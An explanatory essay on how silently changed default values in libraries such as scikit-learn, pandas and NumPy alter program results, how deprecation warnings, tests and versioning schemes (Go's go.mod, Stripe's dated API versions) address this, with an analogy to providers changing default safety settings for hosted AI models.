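# Silently changed default values: what library deprecation practice suggests for safety settings in AI systems

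## How can a changed default value alter a program that nobody edited?

A default value is the value a system uses for a setting when nobody specifies one. For example, a word processor opens each new document with a default font and size, and most people start typing without choosing either. Most software uses libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that other people write and maintain. A library function often has more settings than its users want to think about. The library's maintainers choose a reasonable default for each setting, and programs that call the function use those defaults unless they specify other values. If the maintainers later change a default, a program that doesn't specify that setting can start to behave differently, even though nobody has edited its code.

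Companies that offer AI models over the internet also set default values for developers who build on them, including some that concern safety. The way a changed default alters a program is easier to see in libraries, because anyone can run the old and new versions side by side.

In Python, a programmer gives an argument (an input to a function) a default by writing a value next to its name:

```python
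def is_spam(score, threshold=0.8):
    return score >= threshold
```

The caller must supply a score but can leave out the threshold, in which case Python uses 0.8. So `is_spam(0.7)` gives False, while `is_spam(0.7, threshold=0.6)` gives True. Defaults save more typing when a function has many arguments. *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries* (Montandon, Silva and colleagues, 2024) counts fourteen arguments for SVC, a classifier in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and a user can create an SVC without setting any of them.

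The 0.8 sits in the library's file, though, and not in the caller's. Python works out a default at the place where the programmer defines the function, as Python's own tutorial explains, so nothing in the caller's program can adjust it short of passing a value. A caller who omits the threshold has in effect accepted whatever number the maintainers write there, in this version and in later ones. In symbols:

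output = f(input, explicit settings, defaults of version v)

The function is f, and the explicit settings are the ones the caller wrote out. The defaults only fill the gaps the caller left. Suppose the maintainers of the spam filter decide that it misses too much, and release version v+1 with `threshold=0.6`. The call `is_spam(0.7)` has the same input as before and the same explicit settings, namely none. Only the third term has moved, and the answer flips from False to True. A caller who had written `is_spam(0.7, threshold=0.8)` still gets False. (A new release can also change f itself, and then writing out every setting is no protection.)

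The program has to move from v to v+1, but this can happen without a decision by its author. Someone may set the program up on a new computer, where the installer fetches the newest release of the library. Or the program may use a second library that requires a newer version of the first. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies of breaking changes and describes how they pass along chains of dependencies to applications whose authors never started an upgrade.

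### Loud and silent failures

Programmers call a change to a library or service a breaking change if it can make software that relies on it fail or behave differently. Some breaking changes are easy to notice. In 2018 scikit-learn's developers renamed the function `calinski_harabaz_score` to add a missing "s", and scheduled the old spelling for removal in version 0.23. Once the old name is gone, a program that still uses it stops with an error that names the missing function, so the program's author finds out the first time that line runs and knows where to look.

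When a library changes a default value, the function keeps its name and arguments, but its results can change. Montandon and colleagues coined the term "default argument breaking change" for cases where they do. The program still runs to the end and returns an answer that may look reasonable, so nothing alerts the user. Chen and colleagues compared 43 methods for detecting breaking changes and found high accuracy on changes to a library's syntax, such as a missing function, but limited coverage of changes in behaviour. A tool can easily list the defaults that differ between two versions, but whether a threshold of 0.6 causes a problem for a program depends on what the program is for, which is much harder to determine from the code.

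"Silent" here means only that the affected software produces no error or warning. Even if the maintainers announced the change in release notes a year earlier, it is still silent for a program whose author doesn't read them.

Version numbers are supposed to help with this. The dominant convention is semantic versioning, which GitHub cofounder Tom Preston-Werner first wrote down. Under *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a version has the form major.minor.patch. Maintainers raise the major number when they make an incompatible change, the minor number when they add something compatible, and the patch number when they fix a bug compatibly. Upgrading from 1.4.2 to 1.4.3 should therefore be safe, while upgrading to 2.0.0 might not be. Maintainers must also never alter a version once they have released it, so 1.4.2 always means the same code. Versions that begin with zero come with no promise of stability,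 so any release may change anything. The scheme depends on maintainers judging correctly what counts as incompatible, and the specification does not mention default values. Chen and colleagues found that breaking changes routinely arrive in minor and patch releases.

### The gamma setting in scikit-learn

SVC, the classifier with the fourteen arguments, learns from labelled examples how to sort new items into classes. It works by comparing items, each of which it receives as a list of numbers called features. Unless the caller chooses otherwise, it measures the similarity of two items x and x′ with a formula known as the radial basis function, which appears in scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, a chapter of the library's user guide:

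similarity(x, x′) = exp(−γ ‖x − x′‖²)

The term ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two items. Identical items have similarity 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart. The setting gamma (γ) controls how quickly it falls. A training example influences only its closest neighbours when gamma is large, but influences everything when gamma is very small.

The right gamma depends on the data, so the default is a formula and not a fixed number. Up to version 0.21 the default was an option called "auto":

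γ = 1 / n_features

In version 0.22, released in December 2019, the developers switched the default to an option called "scale":

γ = 1 / (n_features × Var(X))

Here n_features is the number of features, and Var(X) is the variance of all the numbers in the training data, a measure of how widely they spread. Scikit-learn's 0.22 reference page, *sklearn.svm.SVC*, includes both formulas and a note about the switch.

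Gamma under "auto" depends on the number of features but not on the size of their values. Suppose a dataset contains only lengths, and someone converts them from metres to kilometres. Every distance shrinks by a factor of a thousand and every squared distance by a million, but gamma under "auto" stays the same. All the similarities move towards 1, and the classifier can hardly tell one item from another. Under "scale", the variance shrinks by a factor of a million, so gamma grows by the same factor and the similarities don't change. The old gamma ("auto") equals the new gamma ("scale") times Var(X). The two are therefore equal when the variance is 1, but when the variance is very low, the old gamma is much smaller than the new one and too small for the distances in the data.

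Montandon and colleagues wrote a script of about twenty lines to show how much a changed default can matter. It loads posts from the 20 newsgroups dataset, a collection of internet discussion posts on twenty topics, and trains SVC on 70% of them. It then measures accuracy, the share of the remaining posts that SVC assigns to the right topic. The script sets only one of SVC's arguments, the random seed, and leaves the others at their defaults. Under scikit-learn 0.21 the accuracy was 0.05, about what blind guessing among twenty topics would achieve. Under 0.22 the same script's accuracy was 0.82.

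According to *fetch_20newsgroups_vectorized*, scikit-learn's reference page for the function that loads the data, each post becomes a list of 130,107 numbers based on word counts, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Under "auto", gamma is therefore about 1/130,000, or 0.0000077. The average square is also about 1/130,000, and the variance of the data is very close to that. In the new formula, the number of features and the variance therefore cancel, so gamma under "scale" is about 1.

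The squared distance between two posts scaled in this way is at most 2, the value for posts that share no words. With the old gamma, the similarity formula turns that distance into 0.99998. Every pair of posts in the collection therefore has a similarity between 0.99998 and 1, even if one post is about hockey and the other about encryption. With the new gamma, similarities range from about 0.14 to 1, which gives the classifier differences it can use.

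*RBF SVM parameters*, a worked example in the scikit-learn documentation, describes this kind of failure, in which a very small gamma leaves the model too constrained to capture the shape of the data. It also shows that a smaller gamma can still work if the user raises C, which controls how hard the classifier tries to get every training example right. The newsgroups script had also inherited C's default of 1. So the bad result probably came from two defaults that nobody had looked at and that worked poorly together on this data.

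The script compares two whole releases, and 0.22 contained many other changes. Running 0.22 with gamma set back to "auto" would have isolated the effect of gamma. But given the similarity values, it is hard to see what else could explain a gap of 77 percentage points.

The new default was far better here, so the example shows an unrequested change rather than a harm. The developers made the change "to account better for unscaled features", according to scikit-learn's release notes, *Version 0.20* (2019), and the newsgroups result supports their reasoning. Even an improvement can cause trouble for someone who needed the old behaviour to stay the same. A researcher who had used SVC as the baseline for a new method, and reran the comparison after an upgrade, might find that the new method's advantage had disappeared.

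The developers announced the change in September 2018, more than a year ahead, and in the meantime the library warned callers who had left gamma unset. scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.SVC* page for version 0.21 also carries a notice of the coming change. In 0.22 the warning was gone and the new value applied. The release notes for that version, scikit-learn's *Version 0.22* (2020), list models that may give different results from the same data and parameters. SVC is not on the list, and the notes' entries on support vector machines do not mention gamma. Someone who upgraded directly from 0.19 to 0.22 would have missed the warnings and got the new results with no message.

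Even a user who read the announcement and immediately set `gamma='scale'` under version 0.20.0 got a mistaken formula, which divided by the standard deviation instead of the variance. The developers corrected this in March 2019 in 0.20.3, a bug-fix release, according to scikit-learn's notes. On the newsgroups data, that correction alone multiplies gamma by about 360. The caller had set the option explicitly, so the change came from the library's formula and not from a default.

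### From libraries to AI systems

A provider is the organisation that develops or hosts an AI model and sets its defaults, and a deployer is a person or organisation that builds a product on the model. A deployer's program sends the provider a request much as a script calls a library function, specifying some settings and leaving the rest to the provider. The deployer may leave unset the threshold at which a safety filter blocks a message and the instructions that shape the model's answers. The third term of the formula applies here too, but a different party can change it. A library stays at version v until someone on the caller's side installs another, whereas a hosted model runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can change a value between one request and the next.

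That the same thing could happen to a safety setting is clear enough from the formula. Does it happen?

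## How often do library defaults change, and how many programs are exposed?

The gamma change is one of 93 default argument breaking changes that Montandon and colleagues found in the Python libraries scikit-learn, NumPy (for arrays of numbers) and pandas (for tables). They then searched a large collection of public code for calls that relied on any of these defaults, and concluded that 35% of the programs using scikit-learn were vulnerable. Other researchers now quote the 35%, but it measures something narrower than it seems to.

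### Finding the changes

Scikit-learn's guidelines call for a note in a function's documentation whenever one of its defaults changes. The note is marked `versionchanged` and gives the old value, the new value and the version. NumPy and pandas have similar rules. Montandon and colleagues searched the source files of all three libraries for the marker and read every note. Of the 179 notes in scikit-learn, they dropped 46 that did not concern arguments and another 56 that described a change to something other than the default, such as the types of value an argument accepts, which left 77 changed defaults. The 126 notes in pandas yielded 11 changed defaults, and the 54 in NumPy yielded 5.

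Scikit-learn's 77 changes took effect in eight releases between 2017 and 2022, but 43 of them came in version 0.22 because one decision can affect many functions. Twenty of the 77 concern `cv`, the argument that sets how many parts a function splits the data into when it tests a model on examples held back from training. The developers raised the usual default from 3 to 5, and 19 of these 20 changes came in version 0.22. All 77 changes involve only 24 argument names, so the developers made far fewer than 77 separate decisions. The study doesn't include a count of the defaults that stayed the same, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that any particular default will change.

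Version numbers were a good guide to when defaults might change in scikit-learn, which made all its default changes in releases where its own rules allow behaviour to change. They were a worse guide in pandas, which made six of its 11 changes in minor releases. The pandas maintainers write that whether a change is a bug fix or a breaking change "is a judgement call". NumPy made three of its five changes in a bug-fix release, to close a security hole.

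### Matching the changes to programs

As their sample of programs, Montandon and colleagues used Jupyter notebooks, which combine code with its output and are popular among data scientists. Another team had gathered 847,881 of them from the code-sharing site GitHub in September and October 2020. Of these, 194,099 imported scikit-learn, and more imported pandas or NumPy.

Python doesn't require programmers to declare what kind of object a variable holds, so it is hard to tell from a program's text which function a call will reach. The researchers therefore used a rule of thumb to match calls to the 93 changes. A call matched if it used the function's name and, for functions that belong to a class, the class's name appeared in the same file. They then paired the values in the call with the function's arguments, by position or by name, and counted the call as vulnerable if the argument with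 the changed default received no value. For example, `cross_val_score(model, X, y)` is vulnerable because it leaves out `cv`, while the same call with `cv=5` is not.

They checked 384 matched calls by hand and found that 366 (95.3%) were correct. Most of the errors were calls whose settings the programmer had stored in a separate Python dictionary, where the rule couldn't detect them. This check measures only false alarms, not how many vulnerable calls the rule missed.

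| | scikit-learn | pandas | NumPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed defaults | 77 | 11 | 5 |
| Notebooks that import the library | 194,099 | 348,899 | 584,995 |
| Vulnerable notebooks | 67,747 (35%) | 73,469 (21%) | 738 (0.13%) |
| Vulnerable calls | 317,648 | 172,152 | 1,275 |

The share for scikit-learn is more than 250 times the share for NumPy, although three times as many notebooks import NumPy. Montandon and colleagues suggest that machine-learning functions are more sensitive to their settings. That may explain why scikit-learn's developers change defaults so often. Exposure also depends heavily on which functions they change, because one new default in a popular function can expose more programs than dozens of changes elsewhere. Ten of scikit-learn's 77 changes account for 79% of its vulnerable calls, while the median change accounts for 365. In pandas, two changes account for 93%. In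 NumPy, one function for fitting lines to data, `lstsq`, accounts for 1,270 of the 1,275 vulnerable calls.

The study also examined whether a notebook's exposure was related to the quality or size of its code. For scikit-learn, the number of vulnerable calls rose moderately with the number of calls to library functions (a correlation of 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match). It had almost no relation to how complicated the code was (0.09), so simple programs can be exposed too.

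### What "vulnerable" leaves open

A vulnerable call relies on a default that changed in some version. Montandon and colleagues did not run the notebooks under the old and new versions, so they did not measure how many of the 67,747 would give different results. A notebook's results change only if someone reruns it under a version with a different default and that default affects the results on the notebook's data.

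The library version a notebook's author used is usually unknown. Montandon and colleagues cite earlier work in which fewer than 14% of public notebooks came with a file listing the libraries they needed. A notebook written under scikit-learn 0.22 already used the new gamma default, so a later upgrade wouldn't change that value, but the notebook still counts as vulnerable. In addition, 23% of scikit-learn's vulnerable calls rely on defaults that changed in version 1.1, which did not exist when the other team collected the notebooks. Those calls could have given different results only if somebody reran them years later.

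Some of the 93 changes could not alter any result. For example, the setting `max_features` limits how many features each tree considers at each step in a random forest, a model built from many decision trees. Its default used to be "auto", which meant "sqrt" (the square root of the number of features) in models that sort items into classes and 1.0 (all of them) in models that predict a number. In version 1.1 the developers replaced "auto" with the value it already stood for in each type of model.

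Montandon and colleagues label these changes "refactoring", which means reorganising code without altering what it does, but still include them in their totals. Two of the `max_features` changes account for 45,844 vulnerable calls, about 14% of scikit-learn's total. Another 16,396 calls rely on a search function's default for `n_jobs`, which controls how many jobs run in parallel and so affects speed. About a fifth of scikit-learn's vulnerable calls therefore involve changes that don't affect the answer.

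It is unclear how far the 35% would fall without the two renamed defaults, because the study reports the number of calls affected by each change but not the number of notebooks. If each of the 45,844 calls were the only vulnerable call in its notebook, the share would drop to 11%. But vulnerable notebooks contain almost five such calls on average, so the corrected figure is probably much closer to 35%.

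The researchers also classified all 93 changes by effect, working from the documentation of each argument:

| Effect of the change | scikit-learn | pandas | NumPy | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different results or behaviour | 58 | 5 | 4 | 67 |
| Speed or use of resources | 11 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Appearance of the output | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| None (refactoring) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

By these counts, 75% of the changes in scikit-learn and 72% of those in all three libraries combined alter behaviour. The paper's conclusion gives 87%, apparently because it divides the 67 behavioural changes in all three by the 77 total changes in scikit-learn.

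For 76 of the 93 changes, the researchers found the maintainers' reasons in the projects' public discussions. They attributed 54 to making the library easier to maintain, ten to fixing bugs, ten to making the library simpler to use, and two to supporting new features. So changes that maintainers saw as upkeep often gave users different results. At least one maintainer thought the users shared the blame, writing that "people use default parameters when they shouldn't".

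The step from "vulnerable" to "affected" is easy to make, and Montandon and colleagues make it themselves in their abstract. So do Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke Me?*, a paper on repairing programs after an upgrade, where they write that changed defaults "affect 35% of the clients" in the study. (A client is a program that uses a library.)

In their review of breaking changes, Chen and colleagues report that changes to shared code in Pharo, a small programming language with its own community, potentially affected 61% of the programs that used that code, while only 5% reacted. They attribute such gaps partly to programmers who avoid upgrading. Reacting here means adapting the program's code, which programmers can do only if they notice the change. A silent change can alter results without any reaction, so the 5% figure can't simply be applied to changed defaults.

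### How common are changes in behaviour?

Changed defaults are a type of what researchers call behavioural breaking changes, in which a program can call a function exactly as before but the function does something different. In their review, Chen and colleagues found that 18 of the 21 studies on the nature of breaking changes examined non-behavioural changes, such as missing or renamed functions, and only nine examined behavioural ones. They attribute the imbalance to behavioural changes being harder to measure.

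The review takes its main figure on prevalence from Kong, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem*. They randomly sampled 381 popular projects from NPM, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, and collected changes that the developers had marked as breaking. They kept 1,519 changes that had a stated reason and classified 68.1% of them as behavioural. These changes came from 131 projects, 130 of which had at least one behavioural change.

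In 203 cases, or 13% of the breaking changes in the sample, the developers had changed what happens when the caller leaves a value out. This was the second most common type of behavioural change that Kong and colleagues identified, after changes to how a function handles particular options. Some of these cases involve no default written next to an argument's name. In JavaScript, an omitted argument arrives as "undefined", and code inside the function can handle it from there.

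Both this study and the Python study start from changes that developers documented, but findings differ on whether developers document most of their breaking changes. Kong and colleagues tested 16,371 individual code changes and found that 173, about 1%, made a project's own tests fail. Developers had documented 165 of those somewhere. According to Chen and colleagues' repair paper, Mostafa and colleagues compared successive versions of 15 Java libraries in 2017 and found documentation for only 27.7% of the behavioural incompatibilities they detected.

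The two results differ partly because the studies used different criteria. Kong and colleagues counted breaking changes of every kind, and accepted a mention in a commit message (the note a developer attaches to a code change) or in a public discussion. The Python study was stricter and counted only changed defaults noted in the function's own documentation. If NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn documented changed defaults as poorly as the Java libraries documented changes in behaviour, the true total would be over 300. It is probably lower, since the three projects have explicit rules for such notes, but it is at least 93.

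### How often do tests catch a faulty update?

Programmers don't have to read every note if their tests reveal the problem. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the result against what the programmer expects. After upgrading a library, a programmer can run all the program's tests and look into any that fail.

In a 2022 study, Hejderup and Gousios measured how well Java projects' own tests detect faults in the libraries they use. They put faults into the libraries and ran the tests. According to *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (2024), the tests detected on average 47% of the faults in libraries that a project used directly, and 35% of those in libraries that it used only through another library. One cause is that many library calls never run during testing. According to the review by Chen and colleagues, tests covered 58% of calls to direct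 libraries and 21% of calls to indirect ones. In *BUMP*, Reyes, Gamage and colleagues (2024) describe a study of 521 Java projects, apparently the same one, as showing the need for tools that analyse code without running it.

Other studies give higher numbers, but they measure easier things. In the NPM study, the libraries' own tests caught 81% of 2,724 documented breaking changes. Those tests were written by the people who knew the code best, and a program that uses a library is unlikely to test it as thoroughly. Even these tests missed 19% of the changes, including one that removed support for an option that controls whether the library follows redirects. That change only had an effect when a web server answered with a redirect, and none of the tests included such a response.

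*Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (Monce, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that records the inputs and outputs of every library call while a program's tests run, repeats this with the new version of the library, and compares the two records. Chen and colleagues report in their review that this caught 96% of deliberately introduced changes in behaviour, compared with 89% for the tests alone. The method suits changed defaults well because it doesn't depend on the programmer having thought to check a particular value, though it still needs a test that makes the call.

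Some library maintainers also run outside projects' tests before releasing a new version, because a library's own tests can't cover every way people use it (Ochoa, Degueule and Falleri, 2022, *BREAKBOT*). But each project must first build and pass its tests with the old version, and the process takes a lot of computing. Rust's developers reported in 2019 that checking 74,234 projects could take up to a week. An NPM trial, also described in *BREAKBOT*, detected 60% of real breaking updates this way, although about 38% of the outside projects failed to build.

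### Why tests miss changed defaults

Running the right line of code is not enough. Take the spam function from the previous section, whose threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and suppose a programmer has written two sensible tests for it:

```python
def test_clear_spam():
    assert is_spam(0.95)

def test_harmless_message():
    assert not is_spam(0.10)
```

Each test calls the function without a threshold, and together they cover both possible answers. They pass both before and after the change. The change affects only scores from 0.6 up to 0.8, so a test can detect it only by using a score in that range. A programmer who had never thought about the threshold would have no particular reason to choose such a score.

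A machine-learning model's output is even harder to test, because there is often no single right answer to compare it with. Programmers may check only that the model runs and that its accuracy stays above a minimum. The newsgroups classifier would have passed such a test after the upgrade, because its accuracy went up. Chen and colleagues describe the same limit in tools that write tests automatically. Without a specification of what a function should return, these tools can detect a crash but not a plausible wrong answer.

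Tools that repair code after an upgrade mainly handle changes other than new default values. *PCART* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) repairs Python code after a library's developers have added, removed, renamed or reordered arguments, or required callers to pass them by name. It performed very well on a large set of such cases, but changed defaults are not among the changes it covers. The researchers knew that code can run and still be wrong. In one of their examples, the NetworkX library removed an argument from a function, so a value that callers had passed by position was assigned to the next argument, where it had a different meaning.

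When a test does fail, the cause may still be hard to find. In their repair paper, Chen and colleagues describe a chat program that used the JavaScript library lodash to pick three random items from a list. After an upgrade, the same call ignored the number and returned one item. Six tests failed, and their error messages named only the test file, not lodash.

The paper covers 100 such cases, all of them behavioural changes that at least one test had caught. The median code difference between the old and new library versions was 115,866 lines. Coding agents running on two inexpensive AI models received each broken project and its error message, and repaired 50% and 60% of the cases on average. In about two thirds of the failed attempts, the agent never identified the library function whose behaviour had changed. More capable models might do better, but the paper does not test any.

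## How do software projects warn users before a default changes?

Tests and repair tools help only after a programmer has installed the new version. Maintainers know which default they will change, so they can warn users earlier. Many projects announce a change and wait a set number of releases before making it. Programmers call this waiting period a deprecation cycle.

When maintainers plan to remove a function, they need to warn everyone who calls it. A changed default is harder to warn about, because it affects only callers who left the setting out.

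### The placeholder technique

Suppose the maintainers of the spam filter want to lower the default threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, and to warn the callers who rely on it. Checking whether the threshold equals 0.8 would not work, because a caller who wrote `threshold=0.8` and a caller who wrote nothing both produce that value. The contributor guide of scikit-learn recommends a temporary default that no caller would choose, such as the word "warn". In the spam filter, the technique looks like this:

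```python
import warnings

def is_spam(score, threshold="warn"):
    if threshold == "warn":
        warnings.warn(
            "From version 1.4, threshold will be 0.6 by default, not 0.8.",
            FutureWarning,
        )
        threshold = 0.8
    return score >= threshold
```

If the function receives the placeholder, the caller must have left the threshold unset. The function then displays the warning and still uses 0.8, so the result doesn't change yet. If this code appears in versions 1.2 and 1.3, the maintainers replace the placeholder with `threshold=0.6` in version 1.4.

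| Call | Version 1.1 | Versions 1.2 and 1.3 | Version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `is_spam(0.7)` | False | False, with a warning | True |
| `is_spam(0.7, threshold=0.8)` | False | False | False |
| `is_spam(0.7, threshold=0.6)` | True | True | True |

Someone who sees the warning can stop it by writing either 0.8 to keep the old behaviour or 0.6 to adopt the new one early.

Scikit-learn's rules require the warning to run for two releases and to name the version in which the value will change. The developers also add the `versionchanged` note that Montandon and colleagues searched for, and a test that the warning appears in the relevant cases and no others.

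In its notes for version 0.22, scikit-learn (2020) announced that the default strategy of `DummyClassifier`, a simple classifier used as a baseline, would change in version 0.24. Instead of guessing at random in proportion to how common each class is, it would always predict the most common class. Anyone who had left the strategy unset saw a warning for two releases. The change can affect whether a model beats the baseline. If 90% of the items belong to one class and the other 10% to a second, random guessing is right 82% of the time on average (0.9² + 0.1²), while always predicting the most common class is right 90% of the time. A model with 88% accuracy would beat the old baseline but not the new one.

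The placeholder shows who relies on the default, but not whether the new value will affect them. `is_spam(0.95)` triggers the warning even though the answer is True under both thresholds. The maintainers could warn only for scores from 0.6 up to 0.8, where the answer will change, but then a user who had no such scores during those two releases would get no warning.

### How NumPy and pandas do it

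*NEP 23*, NumPy's policy on incompatible changes (Gommers, 2018), gives an example where the developers could safely narrow a warning. It concerns `argsort`, which returns the order that would sort an array, in the version for arrays with some entries marked as invalid. The documentation said it sorted along the last axis by default, but the code flattened the whole array into one list first. The two are the same for an array with one dimension, so the warning appears only for arrays with more. The placeholder default is a special object because `None`, Python's usual value for "nothing", already meant "flatten the array". The message said only that the default would change "in the future", without a version number, so users could not tell how long the old one would last.

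NumPy doesn't follow semantic versioning. According to NumPy's *For downstream package authors*, the developers instead warn users for at least two releases before making an incompatible change, which takes about a year at the current pace. In the policy, Gommers writes that a possible incorrect result is worse than an error or even a crash, so silently changing a default is among the more harmful things a maintainer can do to users.

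Maintainers can avoid the problem by leaving the old function alone and giving the new behaviour a new name. Gommers thinks NumPy should have done this with `histogram` by adding a separate function called `hist`. Instead, its developers added a temporary argument called `new`, changed that argument's default one release later, and eventually removed it, so users had to edit their programs more than once. With a separate function, old programs would have kept their results until the maintainers removed `histogram`, then stopped with an error.

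In pandas, warnings can begin in any minor release, but the behaviour changes only in a major one. *PDEP-17* (Aloqeely, 2024), the proposal behind the current rules, also requires the old behaviour to remain for at least two minor releases. The developers had weighed waiting for major releases against changing things a few at a time. *Version Policy following 1.0* (Augspurger, 2019) argued that gradual changes make most upgrades smoother, while waiting confines the breakage to a single release.

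All these promises exempt bug fixes. NumPy exempts fixes for clear bugs, though it may delay one that would seriously affect users. In pandas, a bug fix needs no deprecation cycle, but the maintainers may treat one with a large impact as a breaking change. A default that works badly is hard to classify, because one maintainer may see a bug where another sees a poor choice. The same change can therefore come with a year of warnings or with none. In scikit-learn, the new default for gamma came after a long warning, while the correction to its formula came in a bug-fix release.

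### Why people miss the warnings

By default, Python hides `DeprecationWarning`, the type of warning that programmers use most often for upcoming changes. *PEP 565* (Coghlan, 2017), a proposal that Python's developers adopted, explains why. Many people who run Python programs are not programmers. When a program used a function that was about to be removed, these users saw a `DeprecationWarning` every time they ran it and could do little except complain to the program's author. Python therefore began hiding these warnings in versions 2.7 and 3.2.

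The people who could have acted on the warnings then stopped seeing them too. Coghlan's proposal made some of them visible again in Python 3.7, and Python's current documentation describes the same behavior. Python shows a `DeprecationWarning` from code that someone runs directly, such as a script or a line typed at the prompt, but hides one from a module that the script imports.

Suppose a script calls a mail library, which calls `is_spam` without a threshold. Because the call to `is_spam` is in the library's code, the script's user sees no `DeprecationWarning`. The library's developers should see the warning when they run their tests. Python's built-in test runner turns hidden warnings on, but Coghlan found that many other test runners did not, and that even the built-in one missed warnings in some situations.

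A `FutureWarning`, by contrast, appears everywhere by default. Before version 0.22, scikit-learn's developers used their own filter to force Python to show their deprecation warnings, and it sometimes interfered with users' filters. From 0.22 they used `FutureWarning` for deprecations instead, according to the release notes. The user of a script now sees a message about a call in somebody else's library, which Python's developers had tried to prevent, and can't add the missing argument without editing that library.

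Under pandas' *Policies*, library developers see a new warning first, which gives them time to adapt. The warning stays hidden from other users until the last minor release before the change.

Users can miss a warning even when it is displayed. By default, Python prints a warning once for each place in the code that triggers it. On a server, that may be one line in a log file, soon after the program starts. Users can also turn warnings off. *Mitigating python deprecation message frustrations*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, includes a one-line setting for this and instructions for sending every warning to a file. Gommers tells NumPy's developers to assume that most users do not notice deprecation warnings.

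The warning also exists only in the releases between the announcement and the change. According to Gommers, some users wait more than one or two years before they upgrade, which is longer than NumPy's minimum cycle. They can skip every release that contains the warning, as in an upgrade from scikit-learn 0.19 to 0.22.

Deprecation warnings recently failed in urllib3, a library for web requests that is among the three most downloaded Python packages. Its developers had marked two methods for removal, and each use of them triggered a `DeprecationWarning`. Larson, who works on urllib3, writes in *Deprecations via warnings don’t work for Python libraries* that these warnings ran for more than three years. The developers removed the methods in version 2.6.0 on 5 December 2025. According to *9th December 2025* (2025), a post on Simon Willison's blog, they had to restore them within days because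 widely used packages such as kubernetes-client still called them. Larson concluded that `DeprecationWarning` "in its current state does not work for deprecating APIs".

The urllib3 developers learned that their warnings had failed when the removal broke other people's software. If they had changed a default instead, they might have taken the lack of complaints as a sign that everyone had read the warnings.

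### Does advance notice change what users do?

Changed defaults are hard to study from the outside, because a program may keep running whether or not its author saw a warning. Programmers' responses are easier to measure when something they rely on is about to stop working. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that moved programs off AI models withdrawn by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and compared the dates of those changes with the announced shutdown dates.

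An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown. The median change came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Two people read a sample of the changes and classed only 40% of the late ones as repairs to a working product, so the 82% figure doesn't measure how many programs had broken in use. Some of the other late changes were to programs that nobody was using at the time. The search may also have overrepresented late changes, because its terms included an error message that appears only after a shutdown.

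Users tended to act earlier when they had longer notice. For Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the changes came late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before it closed its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, and 13% of the changes came late. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice period lowers the odds of a late change by about 60%.

Longer notice went with a smaller share of late changes, but the evidence comes from only 13 shutdowns. The correlation was −0.53, and one that strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. One OpenAI model had 183 days' notice, and 97% of changes were still late. Moving off the Assistants API also meant rewriting code instead of replacing a model's name, which may have made people plan ahead regardless of the notice. Experience didn't seem to help much. Among 85 projects that went through two or more shutdowns,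 the late share was 73% both the first time and later.

Programmers who ignore the notice that a model is being withdrawn find out when it stops working, but users of a changed default may never find out. Kim also notes that earlier studies found that library users often ignore deprecation warnings. A warning therefore seems unlikely to reach most of the people who rely on a default, although a long deprecation cycle with a definite date probably reaches more of them than a short one.

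### Defaults that wait for the user

Some projects let each program declare which version it expects. These projects keep that version's defaults until the declaration changes, so they don't depend on users reading warnings.

Each program written in the Go programming language has a file called `go.mod`, which names a version of Go in a line such as `go 1.21`. When Go's developers make a change that could break existing programs, they usually keep the old behaviour available through a switch called a GODEBUG setting. According to Go's documentation, a newer version of Go reads the line in `go.mod` and sets these switches to match the older version as closely as possible.

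Go 1.22 raised the minimum version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, that a program accepts by default from TLS 1.0 to the more secure TLS 1.2. If a programmer installs Go 1.22 but leaves `go 1.21` in the `go.mod` file, the program still accepts TLS 1.0. It moves to the new minimum when the programmer updates that line or changes the relevant `GODEBUG` setting directly.

In the formula from the first section, a single version number v covered both the function and its defaults. Go separates the two:

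output = f<sub>v</sub>(input, explicit settings, defaults of version w)

Here v is the version of Go that builds the program, and w is the version the programmer declared. The programmer can raise v to get faster code and bug fixes without changing w. Raising w can switch many defaults at once, possibly without warning, but the programmer has to do it deliberately and so knows when to look for differences. Go reads these settings only from the main program's file, so the libraries that the program uses can't choose them.

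Cox (2022), who designed the scheme, wanted to make upgrades safer for large projects. About one change a year in Go had been breaking Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. For instance, Go 1.17 stopped accepting internet addresses with extra leading zeros. Some Kubernetes users might have stored such addresses, so the Kubernetes developers had to copy the old code into their own project before they could upgrade. Many of Go's risky changes already came with a switch, but programmers had to know it existed. Once the switches were tied to `go.mod`, programmers no longer had to look them up.

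Where possible, Go also counts how often an old setting changes what a program does, which the placeholder technique can't show. If the count stays at zero in normal use, the programmer has good evidence that the new default is safe to adopt.

The old behaviour is available only for a limited time. Go's developers promise to keep each switch for at least two years, or four releases, with exceptions for security releases. In Go 1.27 they removed six switches along with the one for TLS 1.0. A program that still relied on the TLS 1.0 switch would then have to change or stay on an older version of Go.

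### Dated versions of a web service

The payments company Stripe does something similar for a service that runs on its own computers. Each request that developers send to the service over the internet can include a header (a line of extra information) with a dated version. The current version is 2026-11-18.endive, according to Stripe's *Versioning*. If neither the header nor a client library sets the version, the request uses the default version of the customer's account. An account's first request fixes this default at the version current at the time, according to *Why Doesn't Stripe Automatically Upgrade API Versions?*, an article by a Stripe engineer.

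One change in the article is to a default. Stripe's payment records used to include the details of any dispute, and now include them only if the developer asks for them. Stripe gave the change a new version number, so existing customers kept getting the details. The company considered upgrading customers automatically when a change couldn't affect them. But it can see only that a customer requests payment records, not whether the customer's program reads the dispute details, so it leaves the upgrade to the customer.

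Stripe's Python library saves developers from writing requests by hand. Since version 6, its requests have used the service version that was current when Stripe released that copy of the library. Upgrading the library can therefore also change how the service behaves.

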